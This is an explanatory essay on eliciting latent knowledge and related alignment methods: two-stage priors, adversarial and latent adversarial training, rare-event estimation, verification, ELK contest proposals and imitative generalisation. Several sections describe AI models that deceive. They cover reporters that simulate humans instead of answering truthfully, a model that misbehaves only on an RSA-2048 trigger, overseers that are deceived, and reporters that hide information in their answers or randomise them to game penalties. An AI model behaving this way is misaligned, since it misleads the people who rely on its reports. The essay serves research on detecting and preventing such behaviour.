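Christiano proposed separating truth from relevance. Developers could ask f+ closed questions, only to find out what the model represents. They could then use debate to decide which longer answer was better, and use f+ to check the factual claims. He also wanted to relax the agreement requirement so that f+ would only have to give answers that f− rated as plausible.

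The reader accepted the softer requirement but thought the debate mostly moved the problem to the judge. A model that judges debates could learn to predict what human judges would say, just as a model that answers questions could learn to predict human answers. This is a fair objection to using the debate's verdicts, but a reliable f+ would be valuable without them. A user who suspected something was wrong could ask "Is someone threatening Alice?" and get a true answer, even if the model was poor at deciding what to mention unprompted.

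Christiano agreed that open-ended questions would need a lot of work, first in theory and then in experiments. He wanted to leave them for later because he thought other problems were very likely to make this whole family of approaches fail first.

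## Checking agreement by adversarial training

Hubinger wanted to fix the known flaws in these priors before turning any of them into a training loss. Christiano had already written a loss for his version, which compares the heads only on the training set. Nobody seems to have published an implementation of either version, so the evidence comes from related methods tried on other problems.

### The loss and its integral

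Christiano's loss, given in full above, weighs the first head's fit to the labels against the distance each draw moves the weights (from w₀ to w₁, then to w₂) and the heads' average disagreement C, multiplied by λ. An infinite λ would forbid disagreement outright, but Christiano kept it finite so that the loss changes smoothly and gradient descent can follow it. The last term, −log Z(w₁), credits the bits saved, where

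Z(w₁) = ∫ exp(−|w − w₁|² − λC(w)) dw.

If only one draw in a million around w₁ makes the heads agree, Z is a million times smaller than if they always agreed, and −log Z adds 13.8 natural-log units, or about 20 bits, to the score.

The difficulty is that Z depends on w₁. Differentiating the whole loss with respect to w₁ gives

2(w₂ − w̄) − 2(w₁ − w₀),

where w̄ is the average setting that the second draw would return from w₁ without any labels. The first term moves w₁ in the direction that leads from settings where the heads merely agree to a setting where they agree and also fit the labels. To calculate w̄, one has to search for settings near w₁ that make the heads agree, and each change to w₁ makes the last search out of date. If w₁ takes 100,000 steps and each search takes 10,000, training needs a billion steps.

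Christiano hoped to avoid this. A small change in w₁ should shift the best second-stage weights only slightly, so training could keep the weights from the previous search and improve them by one step each time w₁ moves, for a total of about 200,000 steps. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same shortcut. One network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In principle the second network should be retrained from scratch whenever the first changes, but in practice developers alternate small updates to both.

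The shortcut searches only near the current weights, while the integral covers all possible weights. If the heads could also agree in a very different way, the search would miss it and the loss would credit the model with too many bits. Suppose the heads agree in one draw in 2^6,000, but the search finds only a kind of agreement that occurs in one draw in 2^10,000. The loss then credits the model with 4,000 too many bits.

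Christiano's answer was to count savings along the path that training takes, not over the whole space. Training would update w₂ in the ordinary way and adjust w₁ at each step so that the update to w₂ reduced disagreement as much as possible. The first stage would thus push the heads apart in a way that learning about the world pushes them back together. This seems reasonable to try, but it isn't clearly the same as the two-stage prior, and the bit counts for that prior don't automatically carry over.

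### A second model that looks for disagreements

To check every possible input, C has to become the worst disagreement on any input instead of the average over the training set. Hubinger proposed a "GAN-like adversarial setup" for this without working out the details. A simple version might look like this, where the guard is the head that selects questions people should understand:

```
failures = []
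repeat:
    repeat several times:
        x, q = adversary proposes an input and a question
        score = guard(x, q) * disagreement(head1(x, q), head2(x, q))
        update the adversary to raise the score
        if score > threshold: add (x, q) to failures

    batch = sample of labelled training examples
    cases = sample of failures
    loss = error of head1 on batch
           + λ * average score on cases
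           + penalty for distance from the initial weights
    update the model to lower the loss
until the adversary finds nothing new for many rounds
```

Nobody has to label the adversary's inputs, which makes the search much cheaper than a search for false answers.

But this loop only penalises disagreement, so two copies of a human simulator pass because they agree on every input. The translator's advantage is supposed to come from Z. For the all-inputs check, every setting of the weights inside that integral needs its own search for the worst input, so training involves a search over inputs, inside a search over second-stage weights, inside the search for w₁. Alternating small steps might still work with three levels, but Christiano's argument for it covered only two.

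The adversary also has to be good at finding severe disagreements. If it finds the worst input exactly, the gradient at that input is also the gradient of the worst-case disagreement, under the conditions of Danskin's theorem. If it finds only a mild disagreement about chairs, training corrects that one and may leave a much worse disagreement about blackmail uncorrected.

### Documents the adversary can't forge

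*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes an attack that works because the adversary has limited abilities. Anyone with a person's public key can check their digital signature, but only someone with the matching private key can produce one. Suppose the training data contain Alice's public key and thousands of her signed letters. The attacker pairs a human simulator with a check that passes if either a document lacks Alice's signature or the world model can predict its second half from its first.

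A test for a signature takes few bits to specify, unlike a general test for whether an input is real. The attacker's gain depends on which signed documents the adversary can propose.

| Adversary | Signed documents it can propose | Effect of the attacker's check |
|---|---|---|
| Can forge signatures | Every possible one | No world model passes, so the attack fails |
| Can copy from the dataset but not forge | Alice's real letters | Only world models that predict her letters pass, which saves many bits |
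| Has never seen the dataset and can't forge | None | Every world model passes, which saves nothing |

The second adversary is the realistic one, and it leaks the dataset back into the prior. Agreement with the translator then saves fewer additional bits, which also happens with predicting half of each training video.

Hubinger's remedy was to keep the dataset away from the adversary, but he thought this might make the prior essentially impossible to implement in machine learning. An adversary that has never been trained on photographs will mostly propose coloured noise, which the guard should exempt because people can't answer questions about it. To find a room with a half-hidden chair, the adversary needs some information about what rooms look like. Withholding the dataset also may not be enough, because the adversary learns from the responses of a model trained on it, and trained models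 can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

### Describing an input without producing it

The same asymmetry, in which an input is easy to recognise but hard to produce, can hide bad behaviour from any adversary that has to supply concrete examples. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published at the time. The adversary can't trigger the bad behaviour without factoring the number, but someone might publish the factors after the model is in use.

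Christiano's proposal was to let the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then examines the model and judges how it would behave. Hubinger called such a description α a pseudo-input and estimated the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use as the largest value, over all descriptions, of

P(the input fits α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that the input fits α).

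If one input in a million contains the factors and the model then misbehaves 99% of the time, the product of the two probabilities is about one in a million. Each product is the probability of one group of failures, so the largest product can be well below the total failure rate. With a thousand unrelated triggers like this one, the total would be about one in a thousand, but the formula would still give one in a million.

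Christiano also wanted to limit which descriptions count, because a good model has to be able to pass. The description "an input on which the model does something terrible" would be unfair because it already assumes the failure. Hubinger preferred to allow almost any description and weight each one by its probability.

This would remove the advantage of unforgeable signatures when comparing heads. An adversary could propose "a letter with Alice's signature whose second half is not the one the world model predicts", and the overseer could conclude that the attacker's check would fail on it. But Hubinger's weighting by probability would be a mistake here, because Alice's real letters are far more likely to turn up than forged ones, and the weighting would bring that information about the real world back into the prior. Weighting makes sense for a company worried about failures in actual use,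 but the two-stage prior must also count unlikely inputs.

The overseer is the method's weak point. In Hubinger's design, it is an amplified version of the model it inspects, helped by people and extra computation, so if the model is deceptive, the overseer may be too. He suggested using an earlier version that developers already trust, which works only if the new model can't learn to deceive the old one between inspections. The overseer's tools for reading a network's internal state would also have to stay accurate despite deliberate deception.

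Latent adversarial training does without descriptions and changes the internal state directly. The adversary adds a vector δ to the activations h(x), the numbers that a layer of the network passes on, and training minimises the loss at the worst δ within some limit:

minimise over weights: max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(h(x) + δ).

If some direction in the activations represents "this letter has a valid signature", the adversary can push the state that way without forging a signature. Because activations are continuous, the adversary can also follow gradients, which is harder to do with words. The limit ε is difficult to choose. The adversary can't reach the dangerous state if ε is too small, but if ε is too large, it can create states that no input would produce, such as one in which the labeller has forgotten what a chair is. The heads would disagree in that state, and training would penalise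 a good pair for it.

### People as adversaries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the most detailed early attempt at a search of this kind, and is still useful as historical evidence of how well such a search works. The researchers trained a classifier to screen a language model's story continuations and reject any sentence that added a physical injury to a character. Contractors wrote continuations that contained such injuries but that the classifier rated as safe, and the researchers then trained the classifier on these.

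Their first round collected 1,492 training examples written by hand. GPT-3 paraphrased some of these to produce 12,514 more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904. The average time needed to find a new failure roughly doubled:

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
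| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. The four versions of the classifier each missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations, at a threshold so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test set of 100,000 labelled examples was too small to rank the versions.

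A few months later, Redwood Research, the organisation behind the experiment, said its original announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, a researcher took about 40 minutes to find a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors had mostly supplied borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low scores rather than obvious injuries. Redwood suspected much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks. It recommended retraining after each of many small batches, so that attackers would have to abandon each trick as soon as the model learned it.

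The comparison isn't entirely fair to the two-headed scheme, because Redwood's classifier was small (304 million parameters) and often failed through poor reading comprehension. People also had to label every attack, whereas a program can detect a disagreement between heads and run millions of rounds. But more rounds don't help if the adversary keeps searching the same part of the input space. Locus Lab (2019), a machine learning group at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same pattern in image recognition, where a weak attack can make a defence seem to work. Stronger attacks later broke the vast majority of defences that came without a proof.

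A failed search therefore proves only that one adversary, with one budget, found nothing. Random testing at least gives a number. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand and a model passes n random tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one disagreement is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. This calculation assumes that the tests and the later inputs come from the same source. An adversary's proposals aren't a random sample, so its failures to find a counterexample can't be used in the calculation. Developers could plant known disagreements and count how many the adversary finds, but the count would only show how well it finds disagreements similar to the planted ones.

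A weak adversary also causes a problem for the translator that has no equivalent in Redwood's experiment. It lets labellers who misuse some words pass the check, as happens when the training questions are only about chairs and labellers misuse other words, so the honest model saves fewer bits.

### Estimating failures that never appear

Some disagreements may be too rare for either random tests or an adversary to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare output on inputs drawn from a formally specified distribution.

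Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by sampling inputs that tend to produce it, then correcting for how much rarer those inputs are in the original distribution. If the output appears in 1% of the sampled inputs, and each of these is 10 million times rarer in the original distribution, the estimate is one in a billion. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and calculates how much of it lies beyond the point where the output would change. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary random sampling.

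Adversarial training has nothing to correct when the adversary finds no disagreement. An estimator might still detect that the probability of disagreement has risen from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and training could lower it again without a single example. Wu and Hilton describe minimising this estimate as a generalisation of adversarial training. Their results make the approach somewhat less promising, because the method that worked better searches for inputs, and in practice it can miss the same failures as an adversary.

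*Estimating Rare Events*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains how the extrapolation method QLD can go wrong. QLD splits each activation into a part that points towards the target output and a remainder. It then combines the first part of one sample with the remainder of another, so 10,000 samples give 100 million combinations. This is valid if the two parts are independent, but QLD only makes them uncorrelated.

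The difference can be large. Suppose A follows a standard normal distribution, and B equals A or −A depending on a fair coin toss. A and B are uncorrelated, but both exceed 3 in about one in 1,500 draws. Pairing the A from one draw with the B from another lowers that rate to about one in 550,000, which is 370 times too low. A disagreement that depends on both values being high would then look much safer than it is.

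Any estimate also needs a distribution over inputs. If every possible image is equally likely, nearly all the probability is on images of noise. If the distribution imitates the training photographs, the prior again depends on the dataset, as it did through Alice's letters.

### Proving agreement

Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a given set breaks a requirement. It doesn't have to construct specific inputs, such as a signed letter or a factorisation, because it covers the whole set at once. Agreement is also unusually convenient to verify, because "these two outputs are equal" is already a formal statement, while nobody can write a formal definition of a harmful answer.

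One simple method carries ranges through a network instead of single numbers. For example, a network might take an input x between 0 and 1 and have two heads, one computing relu(x) and the other relu(2x) − relu(x), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both heads always output x, so they agree. But the method bounds each term separately, with relu(x) between 0 and 1 and relu(2x) between 0 and 2, so it can show only that the difference between the heads lies between −2 and 2.

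Halving the input range also halves this bound. To prove that the heads differ by at most 0.01, the method must split the range into 200 pieces. With ten inputs of this kind, a grid with 200 pieces along each would have about 10^23 cells, and a photograph has millions of inputs. Cleverer methods track how terms depend on each other and would settle this example immediately, but the general problem remains hard for large networks. Developers could make it easier by training the network to be verifiable, particularly if the heads differ by much less than the allowed amount.

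Even a complete proof would cover only the questions the guard selects, so it wouldn't rule out Hubinger's attack with people who understand nothing.

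## Reading answers out of a fixed predictor

A company may already have a model that forecasts well and want to find out what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021, starts from such a model, called the predictor. The task is to train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

### The diamond and the camera

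In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. The predictor takes the recent footage and a plan (a sequence of actions for the machinery) and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one, a screen with a picture of the diamond slides in front of the camera and a thief takes the real diamond. The predicted footage looks perfect, but the predictor probably had to represent the screen to forecast it. A reporter could use that representation to answer "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding it.

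Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can judge, such as simple plans in which any tampering is obvious. Christiano and his co-authors compare the two reporters this might produce by treating both the predictor and a person as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities linking each variable to those it depends on. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". A direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly. A human simulator copies over only the footage and the plan, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

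The two-stage prior helped the translator by redrawing the people in the world model, which is no longer possible once the predictor is fixed. The predictor's bits count equally for the translator and the simulator, so under a simplicity prior only each reporter's own length matters. The simulator also doesn't need to use the predictor's representation of people, because it can contain its own.

The predictor may also use concepts that people lack. It might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast a society's future without representing anyone's beliefs. Christiano and his co-authors worried more about messy representations that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, lists severe mismatches of this kind among the features that make the problem hard. In such a predictor,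 "diamond" may be a very complicated function of many variables, and the translator has to specify that function.

The 2021 report, like Hubinger's analysis of the two-stage prior, is set up as a contest in which one possible case of failure defeats a proposal, even if that case is unlikely. The counterexamples below therefore show that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on a typical neural network.

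### Penalties on length and running time

A penalty on length seems at first to favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. If developers train a separate reporter for a single question, the translator needs very few definitions, but the simulator still needs most of the human model.

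However, the translator's length grows with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on people. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, suppose the predictor represents every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They recognise objects by how these counts change, such as a kind that "moves diagonally at speed 1". To find such an object, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells. Nine bits are enough for a glider, which fits in a square of nine cells. An irregular object that fills a whole block would take a million bits, though the human rule for how it moves is still one line.

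Penalising running time has a similar problem. The simulator must carry out a person's reasoning to answer any question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to read a large share of them, whereas the time needed for the person's reasoning doesn't grow with the predictor. Harder training questions would slow the simulator down, but they help only if the translator can answer them. For example, neither reporter could answer a question about the contents of an encrypted message that the predictor can't decode. *Eliciting latent knowledge* leaves open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a lasting advantage in speed, but presents this as more promising than penalising length.

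One refinement also penalizes the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation it relies on. The translator needs only the computation up to the point where the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator needs the complete footage, because any part of it might contain a clue that people would notice.

A careful thief defeats this penalty. Suppose the thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. It would then answer "yes" before the translator could, so the penalty would favour this reporter.

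### Reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by comparing the 38th variable with the 187th, and its answers would make no sense if those variables meant something else. A simulator uses only the predicted footage, so it would work with almost any predictor. Christiano and his co-authors therefore suggested penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors for which its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage.

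This is the two-stage prior with its parts rearranged. The first draw supplies the reporter, and the second draws a predictor again and again until the reporter's answers look plausible. The real predictor stays as it is, and the imaginary redrawing only measures how many of its bits the reporter already accounts for. A reporter and predictor together then cost

length(reporter) + length(predictor) − bits saved,

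where the saving grows as fewer predictors work with the reporter.

In the earlier example of an unfamiliar world model, the translator took a million bits and the simulator took 100,000. This penalty could close that gap, because it counts the bits the translator saves in describing the whole world model, not only the people in it. The table assumes that the translator saves as many bits as possible and the simulator saves none.

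| Reporter | Total with a predictor of 10 million bits | Total with a predictor of 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Human simulator | 10,100,000 | 110,000 |

With the long predictor, all of the translator's million bits also help describe the predictor, and the translator wins by 100,000 bits. With the short predictor, the translator can save at most 10,000 bits, because the whole predictor takes only that many to describe, and it loses by a wide margin.

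A predictor can be short and still need a long translator if it applies the same few rules to a huge number of parts, as physics and the Game of Life do. A realistic predictor would also have to specify starting conditions, and that description can't be very short because the conditions include people. Christiano and his co-authors doubted that this makes the penalty work, but they considered the question open.

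The simulator can also store a description of the right predictor and output nonsense whenever it is given a different one, which makes it as selective as any reporter can be. If developers penalise length as well, the stored bits cancel the bits saved. If they penalise running time instead, the trick adds almost no time, because one random spot check per question is enough. Hubinger's attacks on the two-stage prior suggest a shorter version. The simulator could output nonsense unless the predictor meets some condition that is short to state and hard to satisfy, such as never contradicting itself, and this might save far more bits than it adds.

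To judge whether a predictor's answers are plausible, people would also have to check its conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to disappear once a thief has entered. Otherwise they could accept a predictor that is certain nothing will ever happen, since it is simple and its answers about quiet footage are plausible.

For short predictors, *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes compressing the reporter too. Part of the reporter is a list of a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle. A search then fills in the rest with any function of the predictor's variables that fits these facts. If the facts and the search instructions took 50,000 bits, the translator's total with the short predictor would be at most 60,000, well below the simulator's 110,000.

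This works only if the facts rule out the simulator. The search might instead return the function "whatever a person would call a diamond after seeing the footage", because that function also picks out things that seem rare, hard and sparkly. Training could include a search for a set of facts that excludes it, but nobody knows whether such a set exists.

### Answers that don't fit together

A simulator's answers can conflict here, as they did for two photographs of the same chairs. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in the footage of only one, a simulator asked whether tampering occurred answers yes for that plan and no for the other.

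*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a subtler numerical example. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the vault's memory, which corrupts nearby locations and helps to take over the camera. The predictor represents this mechanism and assigns these plans a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the footage shows a diamond about half the time. People notice the memory access but don't know what it does, and they still assign tampering only a 1% chance. When they see a diamond in the footage, they consider tampering and stopping the thief equally likely explanations, and rarely believe both at once.

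| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, according to the reporter | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The strong negative correlation in the second row comes from how humans reason about the footage, not from anything in the vault. Developers could penalise reporters for correlations like this without knowing whether any particular diamond was safe.

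A simulator could learn to hide them by finding pairs of events whose correlation might seem suspicious and adjusting its answers to compensate. The right direction for each adjustment depends on where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times to find out would be slow, but the simulator could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N might reveal most human errors with a negligible fraction of the computation. A reporter that overcorrected could even look more consistent than the translator, because the people who judge consistency have mistaken expectations.

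Christiano and his co-authors called this argument far from conclusive. If developers choose the related questions at random, a dishonest reporter doesn't know which answers they will compare and has to prepare for an exponentially large number of combinations. Similarly, in complexity theory, a weak examiner can verify far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Some check of this kind might make honesty the fastest way to stay consistent, but nobody has described one that does.

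### Proposals from the 2022 contest

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming every counterexample the organisers had already listed, so a prize didn't mean the problem was solved.

One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more. Two futures can have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it in the other. A translator gives different answers for these futures, while a simulator gives the same answer for both. Developers could therefore favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the footage, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

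The reply is that a reporter can randomise its answers, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. If a person who saw the footage would give tampering a 2% chance, the reporter can report tampering for an arbitrary 2% of states. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state, and each is consistent with the footage, but they are unrelated to what actually happened to the diamond. Using a state as a seed takes very little code, so this reporter is hardly longer than the plain simulator.

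Random answers would be useless, so many entrants rewarded usefulness instead. In the most common version, a second AI system uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. But the reporter can encode information about that state in its choice of words. If developers allow only "yes" and "no", it can still encode the information in its answers to questions that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Requiring the answers to be consistent makes such a code harder to use, and the organisers gave prizes to proposals that forced them to assume it was still feasible.

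Sam Marks proposed requiring that answers change continuously with the predictor's internal state. Consider a series of thefts in which the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too fast for the camera to catch. A translator's answers hardly change from one theft to the next, while a simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The requirement works if similar internal states represent similar situations, but they may not. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what the state represents, so the translator's answers would also jump.

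Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, propose also changing the predictor's training so that it must forecast from the reporter's output. Forecasts made from a simulator's output should be worse, because a simulator discards much of what the predictor represents. The Alignment Research Center gave a counterexample to designs in which a model of human reasoning does some of the predictor's computation. The reporter could describe an invented room containing a computer that is running the calculation the predictor needs. The human model would then work out the result, and people would learn nothing about the real room from the description.

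Other entrants suggested training a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough that training would select a direct translator. Updating the translator at each step might take 5,000 bits, compared with 100,000 to switch to a simulator. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The approach could fail if the predictor starts to represent the world in an entirely new way. The translator would then need a whole new dictionary at once, perhaps a million bits long, and adding a simulator for the new part would take fewer bits.

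### What feedback alone can't guarantee

All these penalties depend on something besides the correctness of the reporter's answers. Friedl and colleagues proved that some such addition is necessary. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of facts, decisions and rewards with arrows from causes to effects. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward, even after changes in how the facts come about. The agent's honest answer to a question is the value that is most probable under its own model. An evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.

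In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns from the labels. Suppose some of the code has a kind of bug that the agent can always detect but the engineer misses 60% of the time. On that code, answering "correct" is rewarded 60% of the time and answering "incorrect" 40%, so the agent that earns the most reward says "correct". They call this a learnable mistake, because the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

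Random mistakes aren't learnable. If the engineer misses the bug 30% of the time and nobody can predict when, the honest answer still earns more reward. If the engineer misses it only in long files, the agent can learn to predict the mistakes. Random mistakes count more against the translator under a simplicity prior, because the update uses the probability of every label. A simulator that gives "correct" a 30% probability gains bits on a translator that gives it almost none.

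The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof considers two goals, giving the true answer and matching the engineer:

1. The engineer labels all the training code correctly, so the same behaviour is best for both goals during training.
2. Some possible agent is optimal at matching the engineer on all code, including code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.
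3. In training, this agent also earns the highest possible reward for true answers. A training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may therefore produce it.
4. When it later meets a subtle flaw, it answers "correct", although its own model represents the flaw.

The proof is short because most of it follows from indifference. If a strategy might produce any capable agent, it might produce a dishonest one. The theorem is still useful because it rules out the tempting plan of improving the labels until they are perfect.

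Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which rules out the mismatch of concepts described earlier. Honesty is therefore hard to guarantee even when every concept translates perfectly. They consider only questions about the value of a single variable, such as whether a piece of code is correct, not about what causes what.

The theorem on learnable mistakes also relies on a result by Richens and Everitt that sufficiently capable agents must have learned the true causal structure of their environment. That result requires that the best behaviour depend on how the facts are distributed, and that the agent's answers affect only its reward. A reporter that labels finished footage meets the second condition, but one whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out does not. The theorem on perfect training labels needs neither condition.

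The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A prior can keep a strategy from being indifferent. Suppose developers could show that the translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator and that training favours short programs accordingly. The chance of getting the simulator would then be about 2^(−1,000), which isn't zero but is low enough for any practical purpose. The theorem doesn't rule this out. The difficulty is finding such a prior, because each penalty tried so far favours the simulator for some possible predictor.

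Learnable mistakes are harder to deal with because, when they are present, no agent that earns the highest reward in training is honest. A prior can help only if developers accept a slightly lower reward to get a simpler reporter, and even then, enough wrong labels cancel any advantage the prior gives the translator.

In an appendix on data errors, *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests how developers might keep that lead. Avoiding every mistake in a billion labels would take extreme care with each one. But if a translator starts 1,000 bits ahead and loses 10 bits to each of 150 wrong labels, those 150 labels decide which reporter training produces. If developers had some questions on which the two reporters disagree, they could find the labels that most influence the answers and recheck or discard them. Correcting 51 of the 150 would put the translator back ahead.

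## Priors over explanations written in natural language

A reporter has to translate the internal state of a trained predictor. If the learner instead kept what it learned as statements in ordinary language, people could read them and a prior could apply to them directly. Christiano proposed using people's sense of what is plausible as the prior. The Scientist AI project uses a mathematical prior that favours short theories, and plans to train a network to estimate how likely each statement is to be true.

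### Searching for instructions that people find plausible

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of Christiano's method using photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled set D stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled set D′ stand on grass. A neural network might learn that huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like, or that any photograph whose lower half is mostly white shows a husky. Both rules fit D, and nothing in particular would lead the network to the first rule over the second. Most people, however, would strongly prefer the first rule, even if they had never seen a husky.

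The method searches for written instructions z with the highest score, where

score(z) = log P(z) + sum over D of log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is a person's credence in the instructions before seeing the labelled photographs. P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone who accepts the instructions would give to label y for photograph x. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with human judgement supplying both the prior and the likelihood. It works like this:

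1. People compare pairs of candidate instructions for plausibility, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge the labels in D while taking some candidate instructions as given, and a second model learns to predict those judgements.
3. A search uses both models to find the best instructions, z*. Developers keep collecting judgements on the current candidates, so that the models never have to rate texts unlike those people have rated.
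4. People use z* to label a random sample of D′, and a final model learns from them to label the rest.

The final model's training examples include huskies on grass, which people labelled using the instructions, so those people generalise from snow to grass and the model doesn't have to. The final model is still a human simulator, but it simulates someone who knows what can be learned from the data. If the instructions explained what a leg below a curtain means, a labeller would write "four" for the room with the hidden chair.

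The human prior is worth only a limited number of bits, though, so the data can outweigh it. The numbers in the table are invented. The bits lost per photograph measure how uncertain a person with the instructions is about the right label.

| Instructions | Bits for implausibility | Bits lost per photograph | Total after 200 photographs | Total after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are wolf-like dogs | 20 | 0.2 | 60 | 220 |
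| Huskies are photographs with a white lower half | 50 | 0.1 | 70 | 150 |

The second rule is less plausible but predicts the labels with more certainty, so it overtakes the first after 300 photographs. A third text could beat both by adding to the first rule that every husky in these particular photographs was on snow. If people assigned this text 35 bits and it predicted the labels as well as the white-pixel rule, its total would be 135 bits, and it would also give the right answer for photographs taken on grass. The method therefore needs a search good enough to find that text.

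### Instructions that nobody can read or check

For a realistic task, z would have to hold everything a large neural network can learn, which could take a person too long to read. Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help, with models finding the relevant passages for the human. These models would have to report honestly on what z contains, and imitative generalisation does nothing to make them honest. Their work is at least easier to check than a reporter's, because anyone who doubts a summary can look up the passage.

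Searching through texts is also hard because text has no gradient to follow. Barnes suggests guiding the search with a model trained to imitate hypotheses that people propose.

The biggest difficulty with explanations in natural language is that some knowledge may not fit into words. Instructions that let a blind person recognise a husky would have to work through the image pixel by pixel. Sighted people can recognise dogs by eye, but they have no comparable ability to help them with instructions on how proteins fold. One alternative is to make the explanation z a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. A person could then run the network on a photograph and use the notes to see what it had detected.

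But the notes may be wrong. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, the annotated network still fits D just as well. People would have to notice that this detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and coats, and then give the notes a low prior. Barnes doubts that anyone yet knows which notes would let people understand a large network well enough for this. OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons respond to, is somewhat encouraging, because using it taught the team behind it a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

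Persuasive but false instructions are another danger, because a search for plausible texts will also find texts that people overrate. Suppose people's plausibility ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 bits. If the search compares a million equally good texts, the top-rated one will typically be rated about 24 bits too high, so it will seem about 16 million times more plausible than it is. A search that learned what persuades people could find texts that are overrated by much more.

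The labels offer some protection, since the instructions have to help people predict them. But they can't reveal a false sentence whose errors appear only outside D. "A dog on grass is never a husky" is consistent with every photograph in D and may even improve the fit. Only the human prior can rule it out, and for a very long z, that prior depends on the helpers' advice.

### Recording who said what

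The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts with a simplicity prior over theories instead of a prior supplied by people. Theories then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, with links showing which cause which. A world model generates the theories, and a separate network, called the inference machine, answers questions by approximating an average over them. The two are separate because a theory can be short even when answering questions about it is hard. The rules of Go fit on one page, for example, but playing well takes a large network. The inference machine can also practise on cases generated from the theories, so it needs less real data.

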